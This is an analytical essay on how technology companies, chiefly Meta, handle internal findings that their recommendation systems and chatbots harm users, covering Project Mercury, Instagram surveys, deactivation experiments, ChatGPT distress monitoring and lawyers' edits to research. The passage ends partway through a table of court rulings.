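# Why technology firms document harms from their own models and then decline to act

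## What the pattern is and how outsiders come to know of it

Technology companies employ researchers to study how their products affect users, through surveys, interviews and experiments. Some of the research finds harms, such as lost sleep, compulsive use and worse mood. Since 2021, many of these results have reached the public, mostly through leaks and lawsuits. The parents, school districts and state governments now suing say that companies often knew of a harm and changed neither the product nor what they told the public about it. The companies deny this.

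In late 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, designed an experiment code-named Project Mercury that would randomly ask some people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who carried on. In pilot tests, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to September 2020 slides that lawyers for six school districts quote in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). Meta stopped the project. In December 2020 senators asked the company in writing whether it could determine if heavier use among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression, and it answered "No."

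Meta disputes the plaintiffs' interpretation of the research. In a November 2025 statement, posted on its page *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, it said the research "had nothing to do with teens, or Instagram". According to Meta, people who already believed Facebook was bad for them thought they felt better without it, which is a common and not very useful result. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the method was flawed, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

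The contrast is narrower than the plaintiffs suggest, since the pilot concerned Facebook users and the senators had asked about teenage girls. The plaintiffs have better evidence about teenagers from a 2019 internal study, which they quote as reporting that young people blamed Instagram for their rising anxiety and depression. Meta's explanation also has a gap, because if the method was flawed, the company could have fixed it and run the study again. In a February 2026 letter, senators asked what had prevented this and whether Meta would release the design and findings (U.S. Senate, 2026).

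### Four things that can happen to a finding

An internal safety finding, such as the Mercury pilot's, is a result from a company's own studies, tests or monitoring that its product causes or enables harm. The evidence can be weak or strong, so a finding may turn out to be wrong. The products are models, either recommendation systems, which choose the posts, videos or accounts a user sees, or chatbots, which reply to what a user types.

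Once a company has a finding, it can act on it, act weakly or late, reject it with reasons, or shelve it without anyone making a decision.

Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) gives many examples of the company taking action. In 2021 Meta stopped adults from starting private chats with teenagers they had no connection to. In 2024 it introduced Teen Accounts, which limit who can contact a teenager and what the teenager sees. It says that teenagers placed in these accounts saw less sensitive content and spent less time on Instagram overnight. Meta does not tie each change to a particular study, so outsiders cannot tell how long it took to act on a finding.

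The same list includes prompts, introduced in 2023, for teenagers to take time away from the apps. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who hears the federal cases, cited an internal document in which an employee wrote that such tools "served as proof points but weren’t effective at reducing behaviors". She took this as support for the states' theory that the tools were a public relations exercise, which would make the prompts weak action, but she left the theory for trial.

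One alleged rejection concerned filters that imitate plastic surgery. According to the Massachusetts attorney general, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, personally vetoed a proposal to ban them, although senior managers and outside experts supported the ban. Six members of the U.S. Senate (2023) repeated the allegation in a letter to Zuckerberg but did not give his reasons. Meta generally answers such charges by saying that its leaders must also weigh free expression and the chance that a change will harm safety in some other way. Outsiders can at least ask the person who vetoed a proposal to defend that decision.

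When a company shelves a recommendation instead of rejecting it, outsiders have no decision-maker to question. Around the end of 2019, a senior research leader at Instagram wrote a work plan recommending that Meta alert people to the product's effect on their brains and give them more control over their experience. The school districts allege that Meta did not follow the recommendation, but they describe no meeting at which anyone turned it down.

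People will disagree about where a given case belongs. Meta would call the end of Project Mercury a rejection with reasons. Its internal reason was that hostile news coverage had biased the participants, though Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked whether that could explain the whole effect. Publication is also separate from action, since a company can keep a finding secret and still fix the product, or publish it and change nothing. Much of the litigation is about concealment, and proving concealment does not by itself prove that nobody fixed the problem.

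### How the documents get out

Frances Haugen, a former data scientist and product manager at Facebook, supplied the first large set of internal research, which she gave to Congress and the press in 2021. She also filed disclosures with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of listed companies; Just Security counted eight complaints. *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC* (Hendrix, 2021) reports that she accused the company of misleading investors about its part in political division and human trafficking, as well as about teenagers' mental health. On 5 October 2021 she testified before a Senate subcommittee. At that hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn read out figures from Facebook's research, including that 66 percent of teenage girls on Instagram and 40 percent of teenage boys experienced negative social comparison (Senate Commerce Committee, *Protecting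 Kids Online*, 2023). Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, had told senators the week before that the research was "not a bombshell".

An employee who leaks documents can copy only the files she can open, and she will copy the ones that alarm her. Nobody has a reason to risk a career over a memo about a problem that a team fixed in a fortnight, even with legal protection. Complaints to the SEC narrow the selection further because they must concern what the company told investors, which favours documents that conflict with its public statements.

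Discovery reaches much further. In this stage of a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant internal documents and give sworn testimony. Meta says it has produced millions of documents in the current litigation. The plaintiffs' lawyers then pick the ones that help their clients. The court required lead counsel to attest that the evidence they cite fairly supports the facts they assert. That guards against misquotation, but lawyers can still leave out every document that favours the other side.

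Court sealing and attorney-client privilege further limit what the public sees. Companies ask judges to seal documents as confidential, though in June 2026 Gonzalez Rogers refused many such requests as overbroad. In the parallel California state cases, Judge Carolyn Kuhl let plaintiffs' lawyers show several internal documents in open court for the first time, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025). Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential legal advice even from the other side. Under the crime-fraud exception, a company loses the privilege if it used the advice to further a crime, a fraud or, in some courts, similar misconduct. Plaintiffs have invoked that exception against Meta over its lawyers' dealings with researchers, and Meta said in January 2026 that state and federal courts had ruled in its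 favor. Gonzalez Rogers was still raising concerns about Meta's handling of privilege that August, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The public record may therefore have the least information about research discussions that included lawyers.

The companies also publish their own research, but what they choose to publish favors them. Facebook once published an estimate that 3.1 percent of its US users, "as an upper bound", experienced problematic use, which means roughly that people feel they have lost control of their use and that it is damaging their lives. The school districts point to an email to Zuckerberg that put mild problematic use at 55 percent and severe problematic use at 3.1 percent. In The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’*, Previn Warren, one of the lead lawyers against the company, calls the published sentence a lie. The figures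 are consistent if the published estimate counted only severe cases, but then "upper bound" was a strange phrase to choose, because the email put more than half of users in the mild group.

### Why fifty documents do not give a rate

Suppose lawyers obtain 50 documents, each recording a different finding of harm that a company did not act on. The documents alone don't show how often the company ignores its findings. Three made-up companies that would look identical from outside illustrate why.

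| Company | Findings in total | Findings left alone | Of those, made public | Share left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 50 | 83% |
| B | 2,000 | 50 | 50 | 2.5% |
| C | 2,000 | 600 | 50 | 30% |

Company A ignores nearly everything its researchers tell it. Company B acted on 1,950 findings, none of which appears in the court file because no plaintiff had a use for them. Company C has a research programme similar in size to B's, but 550 more neglected findings are still on its servers.

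The true share of neglected findings is the sum of the 50 that surfaced and those that never did, divided by all findings. An outsider knows neither how many never surfaced nor the total. Learning the total would help only a little. If there were 2,000 findings, the 50 documents would show that at least 2.5 percent were neglected, but they wouldn't set an upper limit. Real files are harder to count because one finding can generate many documents. The plaintiffs cite ten exhibits for Project Mercury alone.

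Meta says it has approved about 36 studies of social issues affecting young people since 2022, along with several hundred on other youth topics. This partial count doesn't show how many of the studies found harm or what anyone did in response. It also starts after 2019 and 2020, when Meta did much of the disputed research.

Fifty documents can still prove what a company knew on a given date, who received the warning, and sometimes what that person decided. That may be enough for a lawsuit. The states suing Meta cite more than a hundred statements as deceptive, and Gonzalez Rogers held that a genuine dispute over a single one would let their deception claims proceed. The documents are also good evidence of how a finding inside a company leads to no action. They cannot show how often this happens, so any claim that it always or hardly ever does is a guess.

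The companies also complain that they are quoted selectively. Meta says that plaintiffs have cherry-picked snippets, and that the full exchanges generally show employees talking candidly about hard problems, which is part of how the company finds and fixes them. One of YouTube's internal slides suggested that accounts held by minors in breach of its rules had been active for an average of 938 days before detection. A YouTube spokesman, José Castañeda, called the slide "a cherry-picked view of a much larger safety framework".

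The complaint is reasonable for lines like the one in The Markup's headline, in which a Meta researcher allegedly told a colleague that Instagram is a drug and "We're basically pushers". This is one employee's opinion in a chat, and it doesn't establish what the research had found or what management intended. Survey results and testimony under oath are harder to explain away. When a lawyer asked Zuckerberg whether Meta knew that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users, he answered "Yes." Context might soften even that answer, but it would have to be specific context, and Meta is the one that has it.

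### From the 2021 disclosures to the trials of 2026

Because Section 230, a US statute, shields online services from most liability for what their users post, plaintiffs sue over the design of the product and what the company said about it. In the states' case against Meta, Judge Gonzalez Rogers used Section 230 to limit the claims about unfair design to three groups of features: filters that alter a person's appearance, tools for limiting time, and Instagram's multiple-accounts function. As a result, the public record probably contains more about design and what executives knew than about decisions on particular kinds of content.

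By August 2026, the federal multidistrict litigation, a procedure that brings similar suits from different districts before one judge, included 3,137 cases (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). That is too many to try one by one, so the judge picked 11 test cases, or "bellwethers", five from individuals and six from school districts, hoping both sides could use the results to judge what the remaining claims are worth.

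The main events run as follows:

- 2021: Haugen discloses Facebook's internal research.
- 2022: The federal litigation over social media and adolescents begins to gather cases.
- 2023: A group of states sues Meta. In November Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook executive, tells a Senate subcommittee that he had warned Zuckerberg and other leaders about teenagers' experiences on Instagram.
- 2025: The school districts file their long brief, with its account of Project Mercury.
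- 2026: Juries hear cases against Meta, including one in Los Angeles. A federal trial brought by four states opens in Oakland in August and ends in its second week, when Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion, as the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) reported. Meta did not admit wrongdoing, according to News From The States.

These events produced statements that differ greatly in how much they prove. Complaints and briefs contain allegations. When a judge refuses summary judgment, as Gonzalez Rogers did in June 2026, she decides only that the evidence is enough for a trial, and she must read it in the light most favourable to the side resisting the motion. A settlement without an admission does not establish whether the allegations are true.

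In October 2024 Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide, sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write, and OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases can have evidence that doesn't depend on a leak or discovery. Raine's parents had their son's chat logs and quoted them at length in the complaint.

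## How companies measure the harm their products do

Companies fund research into the harm their products do mostly because they need it to improve those products, even though the findings can become evidence against them. A team that wants to reduce bullying on Instagram has to know how much bullying there is and whether its last change helped. In *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, a guide to files from his time at Meta, Béjar (2023) writes that data drives almost all work at the two apps, so his team pushed for regular figures on users' bad experiences. Such figures also serve as an early warning. Meta's researchers ran an older survey, TRIPS, partly to catch sudden changes in what people reported.

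Companies probably also study harm to help them recruit. The plan for Project Mercury noted that everyone involved had a PhD, and scientists with other job offers are easier to hire if the company lets them study something important.

Research also gives a company something to show regulators and courts. Insurance Journal reported that Meta's spokesman Andy Stone responded to the school districts' brief by saying the company had "researched issues that matter most" for over a decade. A company gets credit for doing research but can be blamed for particular results, so it has a motive to advertise the programme and keep the findings private. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports a more sympathetic reason for secrecy. In August 2026, a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the 2021 leak had shown him how people misinterpret and misrepresent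 such work.

### What surveys can prove

In a survey, researchers question a sample of users and sometimes match the answers to records of what those users did in the app. They then calculate the share of people who report an experience. A good sample provides strong evidence of how common the reports are, but weaker evidence of what caused the experience.

After Instagram surveyed 22,410 users, its researchers wrote that "we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls", according to *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*. Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue in *Social media is harming adolescents* that these products are unsafe for teenagers, but also report that 22 percent of the girls said Instagram improved their body image. That leaves roughly 45 percent who reported neither. Another internal slide describes the result as what happened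 "when they felt bad about their bodies", so the one in three is apparently a share of girls who already felt bad, not of all teenage girls.

The same mistake is more serious with a survey of 2,503 users aged 13 to 17. Of the teenagers who had wanted to kill themselves, 6 percent said the feeling started on Instagram. If one teenager in ten had felt this way, for example, that 6 percent would be 0.6 percent of all teenagers. That would still be a very large number of people on an app of Instagram's size, but only a tenth of what a careless headline would suggest.

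In a third survey, covering 50,590 users in ten countries, 37 percent of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26 percent of all users. Different samples gave similar answers to different questions, so one badly worded question is unlikely to explain the pattern. But all these surveys rely on people's own explanations of their feelings, and a girl who accurately reports feeling bad about her body can be wrong about why.

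After the 2021 leak, Meta published the research slides with notes that played down their conclusions. The researchers were furious. One testified that the notes made it "sound like I was just guessing". In an internal message, an employee accepted that Meta had to resist the claim in public that its products caused harm, but asked "internally why is it so hard to take responsibility" for bad experiences that the company could do more to limit. Both positions are reasonable, because a survey that cannot prove a cause can still justify looking for one or trying an easy fix.

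Results also depend heavily on how researchers define harm. Meta counted use as problematic only if people felt guilty or out of control and also suffered in their daily lives, in both cases "very often" or "all the time". The 3.1 percent estimate of severe cases came from a 2018 survey of 20,000 US users. In 2019 researchers revised the questions, surveyed 42,000 people in several countries and got 12.5 percent. Another 11 percent said their lives suffered very often but that they only sometimes lacked control, so a slightly looser definition would have nearly doubled the total. A former Facebook safety executive testified in July 2026 that the definition was deficient and lacked data, according to Law360's *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies*.

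### The survey of bad experiences

Arturo Béjar, an engineering director at Facebook until 2015, returned in 2019 as a consultant on well-being at Instagram. His team developed the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). Between 27 June and 8 July 2021, the company used it to survey almost 240,000 Instagram users about 22 kinds of experience, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*.

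Each person got five of the 22 questions, chosen at random. One was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" and another was whether other people's posts had ever made them feel worse about themselves. They could answer yes, during the last seven days; yes, but longer ago; or no. Meta's researchers had also included the middle answer in TRIPS, because people who can only answer yes or no about the past week tend to count older incidents.

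About 52 percent reported at least one of the five issues they were asked about in the past week. Béjar quoted this figure to Mark Zuckerberg as the share of users who had had "a bad or harmful experience". The figure covers more than serious harm, because the 22 issues in the survey included seeing too many ads and having the app freeze. But it also understates the share of users who had experienced at least one of the 22 issues, because nobody answered all 22 questions.

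The results for particular harms are more useful. Haidt and Rausch report that among users aged 13 to 15, 13 percent had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week and 28 percent had witnessed bullying. Among girls that age, 27 percent had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts, compared with 15 percent of boys.

Béjar's email to Zuckerberg in October 2021 gave a much higher figure for unwanted advances, 24.4 percent. Béjar later explained that company researchers had given him unadjusted numbers, which were percentages of only those users in each age group who had reported some bad experience. About 54 percent of the 13-to-15 group had done so, and 54 percent of 24.4 is about 13. He used the corrected figures in a later email to Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. The figure Zuckerberg received was nearly twice the corrected one, although Béjar had checked the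 email with several colleagues before sending it. The corrected figure still means that about one in eight users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted advances within a single week.

The survey also recorded bad experiences that Meta's usual measure missed. The company mainly tracked "prevalence", or how often people view content that breaks its rules. Béjar's email described a stranger telling his 16-year-old daughter, who had posted about cars, to "get back to the kitchen". The comment upset her but was far from breaking a rule. He estimated that only 1 percent of people who had a bad experience reported it, and that Meta removed the content in 2 percent of those reports.

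According to *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), Stone called it absurd to suggest that user surveys and prevalence metrics conflict, and said Meta acts on both. Meta also objected that the survey didn't precisely define an unwanted advance. This is a fair complaint if someone wants to compare the figure with a count of rule violations, but it matters less for learning how many 14-year-olds are getting messages they don't want.

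### Project Mercury and the problem of expectations

Technology companies constantly run experiments called A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to different groups of users and compare what they do. Because users are assigned to the groups at random, these tests can show causes. The BEEF survey included such a comparison with a "holdout" group, whose version of Instagram lacked the changes that teams working on these problems had made that half-year. Users with the changes reported seeing fewer violent or disturbing images and having less trouble posting, but they worried more about data privacy. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other issues tested, although the researchers had chosen a sample large enough to detect a gap of one percentage point.

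Such experiments can last for years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nine-year experiment in which a random set of Facebook users saw no ads in their feeds. Several of the researchers worked at Meta.

Project Mercury was meant to answer the broader question of what Facebook and Instagram do to their users. Meta hired Nielsen, a measurement company, and planned to combine surveys with its own usage records and data from participants' phones. The researchers wanted to measure political polarisation, news consumption, well-being and daily social contact. They thought poorly of the outside studies and described their own design as "of much higher quality".

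The school districts' brief reports that people in the pilot felt better after a week off Facebook, but doesn't state how much better. Meta blamed hostile media coverage for the result and stopped the project. Nick Clegg and others doubted that explanation. One employee wrote that "the nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison". Another worried that if Meta kept bad results to itself and they leaked, it would look like the tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful and said nothing.

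Stone has since explained the company's position more fully. He implied that the disappointment inside Meta was with the pilot's method, Fast Company reported, because it had failed to overcome "expectation effects", in which people's beliefs about a treatment change how they feel or what they report. He argued that the result "doesn't show anything about the actual effect of using the platform", according to Firstpost's *What was Project Mercury that Meta quietly shut down* (2025).

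Random assignment doesn't stop participants' expectations from biasing a study of quitting Facebook. In a drug trial, researchers can give half the patients a placebo so that nobody knows who got the drug, but there is no placebo for quitting Facebook. Suppose that quitting has no effect, but everyone in the study has read that it lifts the mood. The people who quit expect to feel better and report that they do. The others have no change to react to, so their answers stay the same. The researchers then see a difference between the groups that looks like a benefit of quitting.

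But Stone goes too far in saying that the pilot shows nothing. Its result could reflect expectation, a genuine effect, or both, and one week's data can't separate them. Meta could have asked participants beforehand what they expected and checked whether those who expected to benefit improved most. It could also have made the two groups' experience more alike, as a much larger experiment did that same autumn with Meta's help.

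### What independent experiments found

That experiment was part of a partnership between Meta's researchers and unpaid outside academics to study the 2020 US election. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app. A randomly chosen 27 percent were offered $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The rest got $25 to stay off for only the first week.

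The control group also quit for a week, to make the two groups' expectations more alike. Everyone had joined a study about quitting and had quit for a while, so the groups differed only in how long they stayed away and how much they earned. Expectations could still affect the results, since someone five weeks into a break may expect to feel better than someone who has gone back.

At the end, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. On an index of the three answers, people who quit Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the control group. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The gain from quitting Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they had tested.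 By comparison, psychological interventions improve emotional state by about 0.27 standard deviations on average.

The best available experiment found an effect on depression and anxiety in the same direction as the Mercury pilot, and suggests that the effect is small. It also makes Meta's behaviour harder to interpret. The pilot slides date from September 2020, the month Meta began deactivating accounts for the election study. Under the study's terms, Meta could not block publication of the results. A company determined never to learn whether its apps affect mood would be unlikely to accept those terms. But the study also shows that Meta already had a better design available when the pilot results came in.

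*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent experiment of this type. The researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. They used a browser extension to block 36 services, so they did not need any company's cooperation. Compared with the control group, the two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely and saw more people in person, but their emotional state did not change significantly. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help.

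| Product | People | Time off, against control | Mood | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (Allcott and colleagues) | 19,857 | 6 weeks against 1 week | 0.060 SD better | Not reported |
| Instagram (Allcott and colleagues) | 15,585 | 6 weeks against 1 week | 0.041 SD better, not significant after correction | Not reported |
| AI assistants (Zhao and colleagues) | 625 | 2 weeks against 1 day | No significant change | 0.10 SD lower |

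The chatbot result is less certain than the Facebook one. Its sample is far smaller, and 86 percent of the two-week group finished the final survey, compared with 74 percent of the control group. This uneven dropout could bias the comparison if the lonelier members of one group were more likely to leave, but the researchers got similar estimates after adjusting for it.

Reviews that pool many smaller trials of social media reach different conclusions. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* reports an average improvement in depression of 0.28 standard deviations, well above the election study's figure. The benefit was significant in trials that limited use, but not in those that required people to quit altogether. Another review, summarised by PsyPost, found that breaks from social media had no significant effect on good moods, bad moods or life satisfaction. Small trials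 with striking results are more likely to get published, so the larger averages may be too high.

A bigger limitation of this evidence is the participants' age. The lawsuits are mostly about teenagers, but the election study included only adults, and all the trials in *The effects of social media restriction* (2025), a review of 32 articles, used college students or adults, with an average age of 23. In the election study, the Instagram benefit seemed to come from women under 25, which is suggestive, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

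### Why small effects do not settle the dispute

People who dispute that social media has damaged teenagers' mental health often cite these small effects. They argue that if the apps were the main cause, people who quit should improve much more. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, replies that the trials test the wrong thing, because they measure the effects of quitting for a few weeks, while the worry is about joining young and staying for years. A girl who has learned to compare herself with influencers may not lose the habit in three weeks.

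The trials also have participants quit while the people around them keep using the apps. A teenager who quits while all her friends stay on may miss out on their plans, and she still lives among people whose habits the apps have shaped. A study that Haidt and Rausch describe suggests that this matters. US college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When researchers asked about a month in which most of their campus quit too, the average fell below zero, meaning that students would on average have paid for this to happen.

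Felton is right that the trials can't rule out the larger effect, but the argument isn't evidence that the effect exists. Felton accepts this and suggests randomising whole groups, such as schools, instead of individuals.

Averages also don't show how an effect is distributed. A mean gain of 0.06 standard deviations could come from everyone feeling very slightly better, or from one person in 20 improving by 1.2 standard deviations while the rest stay the same. The second case would be a serious safety problem for a minority, which would be very large at a company with billions of users. Zuckerberg testified that "3 percent of billions of people is a lot of people" when asked about the 3.1 percent with severe problematic use.

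Haidt and Rausch, who say openly that they are arguing the case against social media, separate two questions that are often confused: whether social media caused the decline in teenagers' mental health during the 2010s, and whether the products are reasonably safe today. A company deciding what to change needs to answer only the second, and for some harms it can do so without an experiment. When an adult sends a 14-year-old girl an unwanted sexual message through Instagram, the harm is clear whether or not her mood would have been the same without the app. The causation dispute is about depression and anxiety, where the evidence on adults points to a small average effect and the evidence on teenagers remains thin.

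### Monitoring what users do and write

Companies can also measure harm without asking users, because their systems already record when people open an app, how long they stay and, with a chatbot, everything they type. According to the school districts' brief, Meta's records showed that 43 percent of teenagers used Instagram between midnight and 4 a.m. at least once a week. Such records don't rely on people's memories, but they don't show whether a teenager was awake at 2 a.m. because of misery or a school holiday.

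Chatbot companies have much richer data. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress. Staff wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside clinicians review them, and used them to detect matching conversations in real traffic. In a given week, about 0.15 percent of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so the figures can't be added to get a total.

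Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so even 0.15 percent of them comes to 1.2 million people.

That number is uncertain because rare cases are hard to count. Suppose 1,500 of a million users show signs of suicidal planning, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. It will flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so more than four in ten flags will be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially. The count also misses the many people who are thinking about suicide but never mention it to a chatbot.

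Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. Some people were suicidal before they opened it, and some may have opened it for that reason. A crisis line would record a far higher rate, and nobody would conclude that crisis lines make people suicidal. A rate below the general population's would not clear ChatGPT either, because its users might have been healthier than average to begin with. To find out whether ChatGPT causes distress, OpenAI would have to compare similar people who used it differently, ideally by random assignment. Emotional reliance is a partial exception, because nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it, but it is still unclear whether the attachment displaces other relationships or fills a gap that was already there.

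Monitoring gives much better evidence about how the product behaves once someone is in trouble. OpenAI can read the replies, and it is responsible for them whatever caused the distress. It estimated that recent changes had cut by 65 percent the share of replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards. Clinicians who judged such replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so it is somewhat unclear which replies meet the standard. OpenAI also gave no absolute rate for ordinary traffic. The share could have fallen from 20 percent to 7 percent or from 2 percent to 0.7 percent, which is a large difference across 1.2 million people a week.

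## How findings are edited, narrowed or stopped

A finding about harm usually passes through several people between the researcher and someone who can change the product. Managers choose the question and approve the study, lawyers may review the draft, and colleagues cut a long report to a few slides for an executive. The finding can get weaker at any of these steps without anyone deciding to ignore it, and the executive may never learn that a stronger version existed.

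Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from Meta, so it can't show whether other companies treat research better or worse than Meta does. Much of it became public through a long court dispute over whether Meta could keep its lawyers' advice to researchers secret.

### Choosing the question and approving the study

In December 2021 Instagram launched Take a Break, a feature that reminds people to close the app after a set time. Adam Mosseri wrote in a blog post that more than 90 percent of teenagers who turned it on in early tests kept it on, as The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported. That figure measures satisfaction among people who chose the feature. Parents probably care more about how many teenagers use it at all. In August 2026 the states suing Meta showed a federal jury in Oakland an internal document that put the share at 1.8 percent at one point. At that rate, 18 out of 1,000 teenagers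 would have turned the feature on and, if the early tests were a good guide, about 16 would have kept it on.

Mosseri agreed in court that Meta had never disclosed the low figure, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). He may not have known the figure when he wrote the post. Instagram also made the feature the default for teenagers in 2024. But a company that measured only the first number would have had an accurate, encouraging result about a tool that hardly any teenagers used.

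A company can also decline to study something. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes newly unredacted documents, filed in October 2026, in which Meta rejected its own staff's proposals to study how social media affects teenagers' health. Meta also set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, the professor who argues that these products harm adolescents. Companies also turn down proposals for good reasons, such as a weak design or a similar study already under way, so each refusal has to be judged on the reasons managers gave at the time, which outsiders will seldom see. A refused study leaves only a proposal, with no suppressed findings for someone to leak.

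After managers accept a research question, they can still stop the study or change its design at the approval stage. Meta, for instance, stopped Project Mercury after its pilot. The best evidence of lawyers taking part at this stage comes from four internal documents that Meta handed over in a lawsuit and then tried to get back.

### Four documents about lawyers and researchers

The documents record conversations among Meta staff from 12 November 2022, about a month after the federal litigation began, to 7 July 2023. The District of Columbia, which is suing Meta under its consumer protection law, found them among files Meta had produced in discovery. When the District pointed them out in 2025, Meta demanded them back, claiming attorney-client privilege.

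Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia read the documents in private and described them in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In the first two, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those passages. The third covers lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk from lawsuits. The fourth covers a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams quoted the verbs in the advice, including "remove," "block," "limit" and "update".

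The verbs in a lawyer's request prove little, since a lawyer who asks a researcher to "update" a report may only want the latest figures. According to *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025), Meta told Bloomberg Law that these exchanges were "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and that nobody had deleted or destroyed research findings.

A later federal ruling supplied some of the missing context, and part of it helps Meta. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang, who oversaw discovery in the federal cases, found that the first two documents concerned the written proposal for a study called MYST. Berman (2026) quotes the ruling at length in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*. An employee had written that the researchers "ultimately" left the wording as it was. On this account, lawyers raised the possibility of cutting a passage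 from a research plan but the passage stayed in, which is considerably less serious than deleting a result.

The third document is more troubling, although it also contains no deleted result. Kang found that it recorded discussion with lawyers about redesigning MYST. In a hypothetical case, a team plans to ask 14-year-olds whether Instagram makes them feel worse but, after legal advice, asks them which safety tools they have heard of instead. Even if the new study were excellent and reported accurately, the company still wouldn't know whether Instagram makes them feel worse.

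### What Instagram's staff could show Mosseri

The fourth document is almost certainly a chat the jury in Oakland saw on 25 August 2026, since the date and subject match. In July 2023 Instagram employees were preparing slides on teenagers' safety for Mosseri and Max Eulenstein, Instagram's head of product. According to the slides, teenagers saw several kinds of harmful content 1.5 times as often as adults, and content about eating disorders 2.5 times as often. MLex (2026) reports that a company lawyer began editing the slides and at least five more soon joined.

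Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, wrote in the chat that the edits "could change the outcome of the discussions". He asked whether the lawyers wanted the team to share the slides at all. A colleague, Meagan Palatino, guessed that they "don't want a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify. She pasted an in-house lawyer's instruction to tidy up the deck "so there's no litigation exposure risk for Max or Adam". Another team member wrote that the purpose was to avoid "more facebook files", meaning another leak like Frances Haugen's.

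In court, Fogu gave a milder account. He said he had been surprised because nobody had told him to hide data from leadership before. But Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* reports that the team could still give the executives the figures aloud, and that the slides linked to reports containing them. Fogu also testified that data cut from the start of the deck appeared later in it, and that the meeting led to Teen Accounts the following year.

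Mosseri said he had not known about the chat and had never encouraged anyone to bring him less information. In his view, lawyers review such material to make sure it is accurate and advise on whether the product complies with the law. But when the states' counsel asked who best understands which data he needs to see, he accepted that a lawyer would be "a less qualified designer than a product designer."

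Fogu's 2023 message is better evidence than his testimony of how the edits looked to the people who wrote the slides, because he was writing to colleagues rather than speaking to a jury. His testimony is the only evidence of what happened afterwards, and he still works for Meta. If it is right, the finding survived because determined staff worked around the lawyers, and the company then took substantial action on teenagers' safety. This counts against the claim that legal editing always stops a finding.

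The workarounds were unreliable, though. An executive might not open a link, and a spoken figure leaves no record. If Mosseri were later asked whether he had heard that teenagers saw eating-disorder content 2.5 times as often as adults, neither he nor the plaintiffs could prove the answer. A less senior or less stubborn team might have presented only the edited slides.

### Whether the lawyers' advice could stay secret

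Courts reached different conclusions about these documents, partly because they applied different law and partly because they asked different questions.

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
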